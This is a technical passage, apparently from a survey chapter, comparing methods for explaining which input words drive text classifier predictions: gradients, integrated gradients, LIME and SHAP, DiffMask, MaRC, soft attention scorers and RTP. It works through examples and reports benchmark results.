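Let $f$ be the classifier's score for the label and $x_{i,k}$ the $k$-th number in the input vector of token $i$. The gradient measures how fast $f$ changes as that number changes. Gradient times input multiplies the two and adds up the results for each token:

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_k x_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,k}}$$

If a token had the input vector (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.1), its score would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. For a classifier that only multiplied its inputs by fixed numbers and added them, the scores would sum exactly to the output. The calculation needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

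Real classifiers are not linear, and a gradient only describes how the output changes very close to the actual input. Consider the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, where $x$ could be the amount of praise in a review. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. But the output would have been 0 without any praise, so the method assigns no importance to the praise even though it accounts for the entire output. This problem, called saturation, could easily occur in a long and enthusiastic review, because no single compliment changes the output much once it is near its maximum.

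### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, from 2017, deals with saturation by moving gradually from an uninformative input, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input and averaging the gradients along the way. For a single input number $x_i$,

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

where $a$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, take a baseline of 0. The path passes through the values $2a$, and the gradient is 1 for the first half of it and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the praise gets a score of 1.

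That is also the difference between $f(2)=1$ and $f(0)=0$. The scores always add up to this difference, a property Sarpong and Commey (2026) call completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. It follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum of each input's gradient times that input's rate of change, and integrating this sum along the path gives the total change in the output. A program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, so the method takes roughly that many times as much computation as gradient times input.

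The scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both sets of scores are valid because each explains the difference from its own baseline.

The right starting point is harder to choose for text than for images, because a black image is still an image, but a vector of zeros doesn't correspond to a word, and neither does a point halfway between it and the vector for "superb". In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) saw no pattern in the integrated gradients scores for a question-answering example, and suspected that the zero baseline was unsuitable for word vectors. A common alternative is the padding token, which fills up short texts during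 training and therefore appears regardless of the label.

The 768 scores for each token can also be combined into one in different ways. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) compares their sum with the length of the vector they form. On film reviews, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.528 with the sum and 0.274 with the length. The length, like the size of the plain gradient, has no sign. Gradient times input did slightly worse with the sum, at 0.248 against 0.292 with the length. My guess is that its signs are too unreliable to help, but the experiment doesn't settle that.

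### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP need no gradients. They make many copies of the text, each with some words missing, run the classifier on every copy, and fit a simple formula to the results:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present in a copy and 0 if it is missing, and the fitted number $\phi_i$ is the word's importance. LIME fits an ordinary linear model to copies near the original text. The version that Brinner and Zarrieß tested used 50 copies per text. Each copy omitted between 5 and 13 per cent of the text's tokens, plus the three tokens after each of them.

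SHAP scores each word by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. If words are added one at a time to an empty text, a word's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that word is added, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 for an empty text and 0.9 for any text that contains "superb", "brilliant" or both. If a text contains both, a leave-one-out test scores each at 0, which is the weakness of blank-out scores noted in the previous section. Their Shapley values are 0.2 each, because each word comes first in half of the orders, where it adds 0.4, and adds nothing in the rest. Shapley values therefore handle saturation better, and they again sum to the total change in the output.

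An exact calculation runs the classifier on every subset of words, which takes 512 runs for our nine-word review and more than a million for a 20-word text. KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary classifiers, therefore samples subsets and fits the formula above by weighted regression. Copies with almost all or almost none of the words get the largest weights. With nine words, a copy missing one word counts 35 times as much as a copy missing four. With all subsets included, the regression gives the exact Shapley values. Sampling random orders is an alternative. Brinner and Zarrieß used 25 orders per text, which takes about 12,500 classifier runs for 500 tokens.

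LIME and SHAP usually rely on sampling, so two runs on the same review can give different scores. Both also have to replace the words they remove, and the resulting texts may look nothing like the training data.

### The hindsight bias

Subset erasure looks for the smallest set of words that leaves the prediction unchanged, instead of scoring words one by one. De Cao and colleagues argue that this method can be badly misleading, although such a set sounds like exactly what a rationale should be.

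De Cao and colleagues use the term "hindsight bias" for the mistake of concluding that a network did not use an input because the input can be deleted afterwards without changing the prediction. Their example is a network that reads a sequence of digits and predicts whether it contains more 8s than 1s. If the sequence has three 8s and one 1, erasure can remove everything except a single 8, since one 8 is still more than no 1s. But the network classifies more than 99 per cent of test sequences correctly, which it could not do without counting both digits.

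The same thing happens with real text. In one example, a BERT model had to say where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, given a passage about the training grounds and hotels of two teams. Erasure kept essentially only the answer and removed the question. The model chose the answer because nothing else was left, but this doesn't mean that it would have found the answer in the full passage without reading the question.

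### How DiffMask works

DiffMask, the method that De Cao and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this bias by restricting the information available when choosing what to mask. It works as follows:

1. The classifier processes the full text as usual, and DiffMask stores its output $y$ and its hidden states.
2. At every layer up to a chosen layer $\ell$, a small network reads each token's hidden state along with its input vector and votes to keep the token (1) or mask it (0). One vote to mask is enough.
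3. A learned baseline vector $b$ takes the place of every masked token.
4. The classifier processes the masked text and produces a new output $\hat y$.
5. Training adjusts the small networks and $b$ so that they mask as many tokens as possible while $\hat y$ stays close to $y$. The classifier itself doesn't change.

If $v_i^{(k)}$ is the vote on token $i$ at layer $k$, then the mask and the new input are

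$$z_i=\prod_{k=0}^{\ell}v_i^{(k)},\qquad \hat x_i=z_i\,x_i+(1-z_i)\,b$$

and the training problem is

$$\min\ \sum_i \mathbf 1[z_i\neq 0]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(y\,\Vert\,\hat y)\le m$$

The sum counts the tokens that remain, $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $m$ is the largest difference allowed. In practice, training adds $D$ to the loss, with a weight that grows while $D$ exceeds $m$.

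A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the small networks cannot learn from hard votes directly. During training, DiffMask instead samples each vote from a distribution that has usable gradients and produces either exactly 0 or a number between 0 and 1. The exact zeros are important because even a small multiple of a word's vector could pass information to the classifier. After training, a token's importance score is the probability that its mask is not zero.

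Two features protect against hindsight. The small networks at layer $\ell$ receive no input from later layers, so they can mask a word only if the information available by that point suggests that it is dispensable. They are also trained on the whole dataset, so they cannot find a peculiar solution for one text. When De Cao and colleagues optimized the masks separately for each text, DiffMask masked every hidden state at every layer, because the baseline vector could be fitted to that one text and produce the right output by itself.

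The DiffMask experiments on sentiment classification use a margin $m$ of 0.5, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as $D$. In a two-label classifier, a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 in the probability of "positive" is a divergence of only about 0.37. The constraint therefore allows quite a large change in confidence, and a word that DiffMask drops may still have contributed to the prediction.

### The digit test and BERT's layers

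The digit task also served as a controlled test. The network first combined each digit with the two digits in the question, then passed the result to a recurrent layer. De Cao and colleagues limited each hidden state between these steps to two numbers so that they could plot it. The digits named in the question formed groups that a straight line could separate from the rest. The researchers concluded that the first step filters the digits and the recurrent layer counts them, so a correct explanation should give equal importance to the hidden states of all the 8s and 1s and none to the others.

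DiffMask's scores matched this answer almost perfectly, with an average divergence of 0.00, compared with 0.27 for both erasure and integrated gradients, and 0.24 and 0.18 for two other masking methods. When given only the input vectors, DiffMask also kept every digit, which is correct because a digit's own vector doesn't reveal the question. However, the test favors DiffMask because the answer is a simple pattern in the hidden states that its small networks take as input. The test shows that DiffMask can find such a pattern, but BERT's hidden states may not contain one that simple.

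De Cao and colleagues' first BERT experiment used a 12-layer classifier fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. DiffMask removed 46 per cent of the input tokens, and the classifier's F1 rose from 37.9 to 38.3. The starting score is presumably low because the task used five sentiment labels instead of two. DiffMask kept strongly positive and negative words for more layers than neutral ones. It mostly kept adjectives and nouns, while determiners, pronouns and punctuation could be removed immediately.

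A second version of DiffMask, which masks hidden states instead of input tokens and recalculates the layers above, gave quite different results. The special tokens [CLS] and [SEP] (the separator at the end) were dispensable as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important. This is unsurprising for [CLS], because the output layer reads its final vector. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT also uses [SEP] to collect information from the sentence, up to the twelfth layer. Almost all the other hidden states were dispensable in the top layer.

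Applied to a 24-layer BERT for question answering, DiffMask showed how a decision formed across the layers. When the question asked where the Broncos practised, DiffMask left their hotel, a plausible but wrong answer, unmasked until somewhere between the thirteenth and sixteenth layers. Even when DiffMask masked more than 95 per cent of the tokens in the higher layers, the model's answer stayed the same over 90 per cent of the time. When the model answered wrongly, the tokens of the correct answer stayed unmasked about 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had still been a candidate.

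I trust these results about candidate answers more than the one about determiners. A small network that reads each token's input vector can learn from the dataset that "the" rarely affects sentiment and drop it wherever it appears, even if the classifier's hidden states contain nothing about whether "the" is relevant. De Cao and colleagues note that BERT can probably fill in words like prepositions from their context, so a word may be dispensable because it is easy to guess rather than because the classifier doesn't use it.

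### Optimizing a mask for one text

DiffMask needs a training run for each classifier, whereas MaRC (Brinner and Zarrieß) needs no training because it searches for a new mask for every text. Each word $i$ has a mask value $\lambda_i$ between 0 (replaced by padding) and 1 (kept). All the pieces of a word share this value, so there are no separate piece scores to add or average afterwards.

From the text $x$ and a row of padding tokens $b$, MaRC builds two mixtures:

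$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)b,\qquad \bar x=(1-\lambda)x+\lambda b$$

The first contains mainly the rationale, and the second contains mainly everything else. If $p_c$ is the probability of the label being explained, MaRC looks for the mask that minimizes

$$-\log p_c(\tilde x)+\log p_c(\bar x)+\alpha_\lambda\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_i\Big)^2-\frac{\alpha_\sigma}{n}\sum_i\log\sigma_i$$

The first term rewards sufficiency, meaning that the label is probable given the rationale alone. The third term penalizes keeping many words, so together the two favor short rationales that are sufficient. The second term rewards comprehensiveness, meaning that the label is improbable given only the words outside the rationale. If a review praises both the acting and the music, either passage might be sufficient, but leaving one out of the rationale would keep the label's probability given the remaining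 words, $p_c(\bar x)$, high.

The last term is for compactness. MaRC doesn't adjust the mask values directly. It gives each word a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and each word's weight spreads to its neighbours:

$$\lambda_j=\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,e^{-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big)$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a width of 2, a word passes 61 per cent of its weight to the next word and 14 per cent to the one after that. With a width of 8, the figures are 88 and 61 per cent. Because the last term rewards large widths, a high weight on "superb" would tend to pull in "is" and "acting" too. A sharp boundary is still possible if the other terms gain enough from it.

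MaRC's second term also partly limits the hindsight bias. In the digit example, it would keep all three 8s instead of one, since any 8 left outside the rationale would support the answer. It would still mask the 1, which is evidence against the answer, even though the network had to count it. This is a fault if we want the rationale to show everything the classifier used, but not if we want only the evidence for the label. Whether "thin" belongs in the rationale for "positive" in our review depends on the same choice.

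Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a BERT classifier that was 96.5 per cent accurate. They averaged sufficiency and comprehensiveness over rationales of 5 to 95 per cent of the words, replacing the missing words with padding. Span F1 in this table counts a human-marked passage as found if it and an extracted passage have more than half of their combined words in common:

| Method | Token F1 | Span F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
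|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Masking five tokens at a time | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Gradient × input (summed) | 0.425 | 0.084 | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients (summed) | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley values from 25 orders | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

MaRC agrees best with the human rationales, but its token F1 scores are less impressive than they look. People marked 31.4 per cent of the words on average in these reviews. Selecting every word of a review with that share of marked words would give a precision of 0.314, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of 0.48. Brinner and Zarrieß also chose the length of each rationale with a model fitted to the human rationales of the other reviews, although they did this for every method. The span scores are better evidence for MaRC, which has a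 clear advantage there, although 0.163 is still a low score. Longer passages also help people assess the rationales, as lawyers did with MaRC in work discussed later.

Only the Shapley values beat MaRC on both deletion measures. Brinner and Zarrieß find this unsurprising, because calculating Shapley values involves adding words and measuring the change in output, much as the deletion measures do. Their point also applies to MaRC, because its first two terms are very close to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and it uses the same padding as the test.

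They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the comprehensiveness term, comprehensiveness fell from 0.518 to 0.304. Without the reward for large widths, span F1 fell from 0.163 to 0.091, while comprehensiveness rose to 0.535. So favoring longer passages lowered comprehensiveness only slightly.

MaRC needs hundreds of forward and backward passes per text, which take two to three minutes with the smaller BERT. The search can also get stuck in a local optimum, a mask that no small adjustment improves even though a quite different mask would be better. Brinner and Zarrieß found that they needed an optimizer with momentum, which keeps the search moving in its recent direction. They also add random noise at each step, because the search can otherwise exploit the classifier's odd behaviour on inputs that no text would produce.

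De Cao and colleagues measured how serious local optima can be in a related case. They optimized a separate mask for each sentence of up to 25 words and compared these masks with those found by exhaustive search. The optimization found a best possible mask only 33 per cent of the time, although its masks overlapped heavily with the best ones (a token F1 of 81 per cent). An older technique based on trial and error found a best possible mask 9 per cent of the time. Exhaustive search is infeasible for a full film review, so nobody can tell how far MaRC's masks are from the optimum.

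### Choosing a method for each text

No method in the table above is best overall, and the best method varies between datasets and texts. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) therefore choose a method separately for each text. They calculate importance scores with six methods: attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME, and DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value). They use each set of scores to form candidate rationales of different lengths, both as top-scoring words and as contiguous spans. They then mask each candidate, run the classifier again, and select the candidate whose masking changes the output most.

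Take three candidates for our review, with invented probabilities:

| Candidate rationale | Probability of "positive" without it | Change from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| thin, acting, superb | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| acting is superb | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The procedure selects "acting is superb". The candidate with "thin" does worse than "superb" alone because removing "thin" makes the positive label more likely, so a longer rationale is not always better. In the experiments, choosing the length for each text shortened rationales from 20 to about 16 per cent of the words on sentiment and news topics, and from 10 to 7 per cent on reports of clinical trials.

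This table gives comprehensiveness followed by sufficiency. Chrysostomou and Aletras adjust both for the classifier's output on an empty text and reverse sufficiency, so higher is better throughout:

| What varies between texts | Sentiment (SST) | Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | News topics (AG) | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, top words | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.43 |
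| Nothing, contiguous span | 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.85 |
| Scoring method only, top words | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.84 / 0.38 |
| Method, length and type | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.06 | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.88 / 0.49 |

The two rows in which no setting varies use the best single scoring method for each dataset, which a user would not know in advance. Even so, choosing every setting separately for each text gives the highest comprehensiveness on all four datasets (tied on two). This is expected, since the procedure selects the candidate whose removal changes the output most, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency is a better check because the procedure doesn't use it to select candidates, and the sufficiency results are mixed. On the clinical trials, varying every setting gives a sufficiency of 0.49, while fixed contiguous spans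 reach 0.85.

The procedure is useful for someone who wants comprehensive rationales and doesn't know which scoring method to trust. But the gain in comprehensiveness is not independent evidence of faithfulness, because the procedure will favour an unusual combination of words if deleting it happens to confuse the classifier. It also has to run all six scoring methods and then test the candidates. To save time, Chrysostomou and Aletras increased the rationale length in steps of 2 per cent of the text instead of one token at a time, which made the search about seven times faster on long texts.

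### Training an explainer in advance

DiffMask avoids a slow search for every text by training a network once to produce the masks. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method of this kind from images to token sequences. Its explainer is a small recurrent network that takes the tokens as input and outputs a mask value between 0 and 1 for every token and every label. Unlike DiffMask, it doesn't use the classifier's hidden states, so it cannot show at which layer a token stops mattering.

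The explainer multiplies each token's input vector by its mask value and passes the result to the unchanged classifier. Its training objective has four terms, which encourage the classifier to predict the correct label from the masked sequence, make it as uncertain as possible about the remainder, keep the mask from being too large or too small, and give neighbouring tokens similar values. MaRC has much the same aims, but the explainer does nearly all of the computation in advance.

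Although the method is meant for text, Berman and colleagues tested it only on DNA. The classifier reads a sequence as 250 tokens of six DNA letters each and predicts the superkingdom, phylum and genus it comes from. Training the explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The explainer then produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes, or about a hundredth of a second each, whereas LIME took 26 seconds for one sequence at one taxonomic level.

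The masks seemed to work very well until Berman and colleagues rounded them. These are the classifier's accuracies, averaged so that every category counts equally:

| Input | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| Masked sequence | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Remainder | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
| Masked sequence, values rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |

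Rounding the mask values nearly halves the accuracy for phylum. Multiplying a vector by 0.25 shortens it without changing its direction, and the classifier can apparently still use much of its information. The rescaling steps inside a transformer may even restore some of the lost length. DiffMask's exact zeros prevent this leak. The rounded figures are the relevant ones because a rationale must either include a word or leave it out, and they show that these masks omit much of what the classifier needs. The masks are also large, with about two thirds of all values above 0.5.

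The method also assumes that the classifier gives roughly equal probabilities to all labels when everything is masked. The DNA classifier did not, because it averages the final vectors of all tokens, so Berman and colleagues had to apply the mask a second time just before averaging. They say that a classifier that predicts from the [CLS] vector doesn't need this step. That would make an ordinary BERT classifier easier to explain with this method, but they leave applying it to text for future work.

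## Training a token scorer on top of the encoder

The DNA explainer in the previous section processes its tokens from scratch, although the classifier's encoder has already computed a hidden state for each of them. A small layer added to the encoder can instead turn these hidden states into importance scores in the same pass that produces the label. This layer can be trained on human rationales, but they are expensive because people have to mark the words in thousands of texts. Researchers have therefore also trained scorers on text labels alone and on the classifier's response to masked text. The meaning of the scores depends a good deal on which training signal is used.

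### Learning from text labels alone

Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, made the scorer part of the classifier, so that it learns whatever helps to predict the label. Their classifier was an LSTM. For each hidden state $h_i$, a small network ending in a sigmoid function $\sigma$ computes a score $\tilde a_i$ between 0 and 1. The classifier then normalizes the scores and uses them to average the hidden states:

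$$\tilde a_i=\sigma\big(w\cdot\tanh(Wh_i+b)+b'\big),\qquad a_i=\frac{\tilde a_i}{\sum_k\tilde a_k},\qquad c=\sum_i a_i h_i$$

In soft attention, the output layer predicts the label from the text vector $c$. Ordinary attention uses softmax, whose exponential function tends to favour a single word. Rei and Søgaard instead score each token independently, to allow for texts with several important words or none. Tokens that score above 0.5 form the rationale.

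The label alone cannot teach the scorer where 0.5 should be. If every score in a text doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the normalized weights stay the same, and so does the prediction. Rei and Søgaard therefore add two losses to the usual one:

$$L=\sum_j (y_j-t_j)^2+\gamma\sum_j\Big[\big(\min_i\tilde a_i\big)^2+\big(\max_i\tilde a_i-t_j\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y_j$ is the prediction for text $j$, $t_j$ is its true label (0 or 1), and $\gamma$ is a small weight, which they set to 0.01. The first extra loss pushes the lowest score in each text towards 0, since not every word can be a reason for the label. The second pushes the highest score towards $t_j$.

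This design treats the two labels differently. It suits a label like "contains a grammatical error", because a correct sentence has no words that people would mark. Sentiment needs one model to detect positive texts and another to detect negative ones. When Rei and Søgaard trained such a pair on tweets, both models gave a high score to "disappointing", which is useful to the positive model as evidence that a tweet is not positive. So these scores, like many others, don't show which label a word supports.

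They evaluated the scores against words that people had marked. In one dataset, CoNLL 2010, the task is to find expressions of uncertainty, such as "may", in sentences from biomedical papers. Soft attention reached a token F1 of 73.3 out of 100, compared with 79.1 for an LSTM trained on the marked words. The gap was wider for negative phrases in tweets, where soft attention scored 19.2 and the LSTM scored 37.0.

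A gradient-based score from the same LSTM reached only 16.2 on CoNLL 2010, but much of that deficit came from the cutoff, which Rei and Søgaard set at 1.5 standard deviations. Mean average precision (MAP) needs no cutoff because it measures how well the scores rank the marked words above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100. Soft attention had a MAP of 87.9 and the gradients 80.4. Counting how often words and short phrases appear in uncertain sentences gave 81.8, so the task is fairly easy for any method that can learn a list of typical expressions.

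### Why soft attention spreads out on a transformer

Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, put the same scorer on top of RoBERTa. The output layer takes the weighted average of the tokens' hidden states instead of the [CLS] vector, and a word's score is the highest score among its pieces. On CoNLL 2010, the MAP was 20.04, not far above the 14.15 of random scores. In one sentence where the uncertain words were "may" and "seems", the scorer gave 0.99 to every word in the excerpt they show.

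They attribute this to the encoder's own attention layers, which spread information across the sentence before it reaches the scorer. If the hidden states of "cell" and "complexity" also indicate that the sentence is uncertain, the classifier can average all the hidden states and still predict the right label. The label loss then does little to train the scorer to rank "may" above the other words. The two extra losses don't help much either, because they act only on the lowest and highest scores in each sentence.

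Their solution, weighted soft attention, raises the scores to a power $\beta$ before normalizing them:

$$a_i=\frac{\tilde a_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_k\tilde a_k^{\,\beta}}$$

Suppose that in "The acting is superb" the score is 0.9 for "superb" and 0.3 for each of the other three words. Without the power, "superb" gets a weight of 0.9/1.8 = 0.50. With $\beta=2$, it gets 0.81/1.08 = 0.75, and with $\beta=4$, 0.96. If every word scores 0.99, the weights are equal whatever the power. The power has its effect during training, when it makes small differences between scores change the text vector more, so scoring the right words highly reduces the loss more. Bujel and colleagues tried powers from 1 to 4 and chose 2 on separate development data.

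This table gives the token F1 followed by the MAP. FCE and BEA 2019 are collections of essays, mostly by learners of English, in which the marked words are grammatical errors:

| Method | FCE | BEA 2019 | CoNLL 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 23.19 / 33.95 | 16.73 / 27.01 | 1.63 / 14.15 |
| LSTM with soft attention | 28.73 / 48.56 | 18.53 / 31.69 | 72.42 / 87.82 |
| RoBERTa, LIME | 24.60 / 37.90 | 2.09 / 31.41 | 57.14 / 78.44 |
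| RoBERTa, best single attention head | 24.34 / 48.04 | 19.69 / 40.55 | 25.64 / 79.82 |
| RoBERTa, soft attention | 32.16 / 48.90 | 22.92 / 35.79 | 8.45 / 20.04 |
| RoBERTa, weighted soft attention | 33.31 / 53.91 | 24.35 / 41.07 | 67.28 / 91.18 |

Squaring the scores raised MAP on CoNLL 2010 from 20.04 to 91.18. It didn't harm classification, since sentence-level F1 was 87.2, against 86.7 for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. The improvement on the essays was much smaller, perhaps because plain soft attention had not failed there.

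On CoNLL 2010, RoBERTa has a higher MAP than the older LSTM, but its token F1 is still lower (67.28 versus 72.42). So RoBERTa ranks the words better, but 0.5 is a poor cutoff for its scores. In the example sentence, weighted soft attention gives 0.99 to both "may" and "seems", but also 0.94 to "not", which annotators had not marked. A few annotated sentences would probably be enough to set a better cutoff. LIME and the attention heads had an advantage in this comparison because Bujel and colleagues used annotated words to set their cutoffs and to choose the best head.

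Bujel and colleagues say explicitly that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. The scores directly affect the prediction, because the output layer receives only the weighted average. But the weights apply to hidden states in which the encoder has already mixed information across tokens, so they are as ambiguous as raw attention weights. The method also cannot explain an existing classifier that uses the [CLS] vector, because it replaces the output layer and requires new training.

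### Long documents

Sharpening the scores was not enough for long documents. Bujel, Caines and colleagues (*Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, 2023) tried weighted soft attention on Longformer, an encoder that can process long texts because most of its tokens attend to only some of the others. The scores again came out close to 1 for most tokens. In each pass through the training data, the two extra losses act on two tokens per document, a reasonable share of a short sentence but a tiny share of a full film review. Over all of training, an average of only 5 per cent of tokens received any signal from these losses.

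Their first change, ranked soft attention, gives every token a target. The loss pushes the highest-scoring $k$ per cent of tokens towards the document's label and all the others towards 0:

$$L_{\text{ranked}}=\sum_j\left[\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{i\in T_j}(\tilde a_i-t_j)^2+\frac{1}{|U_j|}\sum_{i\in U_j}\tilde a_i^{\,2}\right]$$

where $T_j$ contains the top tokens of document $j$ and $U_j$ the rest. This loss cannot tell which tokens deserve to be at the top. It reinforces the current ranking, so any correction has to come from the ordinary label loss. Some human information also gets in, because $k$ can be set from the share of words that people marked in the dataset.

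The second change, compositional soft attention, replaces Longformer with RoBERTa and runs it on each sentence separately. A single ranked soft attention layer then scores the tokens of all the sentences together and averages them into one text vector. The hidden state for "superb" can still contain information about "acting" in the same sentence, but not about words in other sentences.

They tested these methods on the IMDB reviews, with separate models for evidence in positive and negative reviews. Each cell gives the result for positive reviews followed by the result for negative ones:

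| Method | Document F1 | Token F1 | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 5.5 / 6.0 | 8.5 / 9.9 |
| Longformer, attention from [CLS] | 94.4 / 94.6 | 5.9 / 5.7 | 7.9 / 9.0 |
| Longformer, weighted soft attention | 93.4 / 93.5 | 6.9 / 8.3 | 7.8 / 10.6 |
| Longformer, ranked soft attention | 92.6 / 93.9 | 14.1 / 19.6 | 12.0 / 16.4 |
| RoBERTa by sentence, compositional | 91.9 / 90.8 | 25.5 / 27.3 | 26.8 / 29.8 |

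Longformer's own attention ranks the words slightly worse than chance. Ranked soft attention improves the results, and processing the sentences separately improves them further, especially the MAP. All the token scores are low, partly because people marked so few words in this version of the data. These scores are not comparable with MaRC's on film reviews, where the human rationales were much longer.

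The compositional model classifies these reviews less accurately, by about one to four points, because it encodes each sentence separately and cannot connect "My brother called it superb" with "He was wrong" in the next sentence. The loss was larger on the FCE essays, where the model had to distinguish weaker learners from stronger ones. Document F1 fell from 89.1 with ranked soft attention on Longformer to 81.3, while token F1 changed little (22.2 and 21.1). The Longformer classifier was probably using features of the whole essay as well as individual grammatical errors. If so, its rationales should not match the marked errors very closely, and a low token F1 does not necessarily mean that the scorer failed to find the words the classifier used.

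The compositional model also trains faster, taking 436 seconds per pass through the positive reviews, compared with just over 600 for the Longformer models. Very long documents remain a problem because the hidden states of all their sentences must fit in memory at once.

### Learning from the classifier's response to masked text

None of these losses measures the effect of removing the selected words. MaRC does, but its search takes several minutes per text. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) train a classifier, called a rationalized transformer predictor (RTP), to produce masks like MaRC's by itself. In a single pass, RTP predicts a label from the [CLS] vector and calculates a mask value between 0 and 1 for every token and every label. Each token's hidden state provides a weight and a width for each label, and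 MaRC's formula spreads the weights to neighbouring words.

A training step works as follows:

1. The model reads the full text and learns to predict its label in the usual way.
2. The mask for the correct label $c$ produces two altered texts, mixed with padding as in MaRC: $x^c$ keeps mainly the rationale and $\bar x^c$ mainly the rest.
3. The same model classifies both altered texts.
4. The training loss rewards masks for which $x^c$ gets the correct label and $\bar x^c$ gives that label a low probability.

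The loss for the second altered text is

$$\mathcal L^{\bar c}=\max\big(0,\;p_c(\bar x^c)-\alpha\big)$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of the correct label. Suppose the rationale for our review is "acting is superb" and the rest of the review gives "positive" a probability of 0.08. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the loss is zero, so the mask doesn't have to grow just to reduce that probability further. Two more terms keep the masks small and the widths close to a chosen value.

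The third step only evaluates the masks. Brinner and Zarrieß use the errors on the altered texts to adjust the model's masks, but not to train it to classify those texts better. Otherwise it might learn to infer labels from whatever the masks left visible, a well-known problem with selectors that restrict what the classifier sees. Because the mask values are continuous, gradients can pass through them without sampling.

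Brinner and Zarrieß tested RTP on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology, where the labels are ten hypotheses about why species spread. In this table, "imitation of MaRC" is a separate network that learned to reproduce MaRC's masks, and "trained on human rationales" is a scorer that learned from marked words. Each cell gives the film reviews first and the abstracts second, and the first three measures are averages over rationales of 5 to 95 per cent of the words:

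| Method | Token F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.404 / 0.336 | 0.036 / 0.040 | 0.478 / 0.459 | 0.965 / 0.776 |
| Shapley values | 0.390 / 0.301 | −0.029 / −0.012 | 0.827 / 0.587 | 0.965 / 0.776 |
| Imitation of MaRC | 0.460 / 0.359 | −0.016 / 0.044 | 0.652 / 0.503 | 0.965 / 0.776 |
| RTP | 0.466 / 0.362 | −0.029 / 0.088 | 0.851 / 0.697 | 0.975 / 0.777 |
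| Trained on human rationales | 0.514 / 0.406 | 0.001 / 0.005 | 0.638 / 0.396 | 0.980 / 0.730 |

RTP has the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets and matches human rationales almost as well as the scorer trained on them. Its sufficiency on the abstracts, 0.088, is the worst in the table. It classifies as accurately as an ordinary classifier and produces a rationale in one pass, while MaRC and the Shapley values need hundreds.

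The deletion scores in the table are hard to compare directly, because MaRC, the Shapley values and the imitation network all explain the same ordinary classifier, while RTP explains its own predictions. RTP uses one encoder for both its label and its masks, so the mask losses also change the encoder that classifies. Its comprehensiveness could be high because the masks are good, or because training produced a classifier that depends on fewer words and is easier to explain. Either would be useful to someone building a new classifier, but only the first would make RTP a better explanation method than Shapley values. RTP's training losses also closely resemble the two deletion measures, as MaRC's do.

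The imitation network provides cleaner evidence that training a scorer helps. It learned only from MaRC's masks and explains the same classifier, yet it matches human rationales better than MaRC and has higher comprehensiveness on both datasets. Brinner and Zarrieß think this is because a search on a single text can exploit quirks of that text. These quirks differ between texts, so a network trained on many masks learns mainly what the masks have in common.

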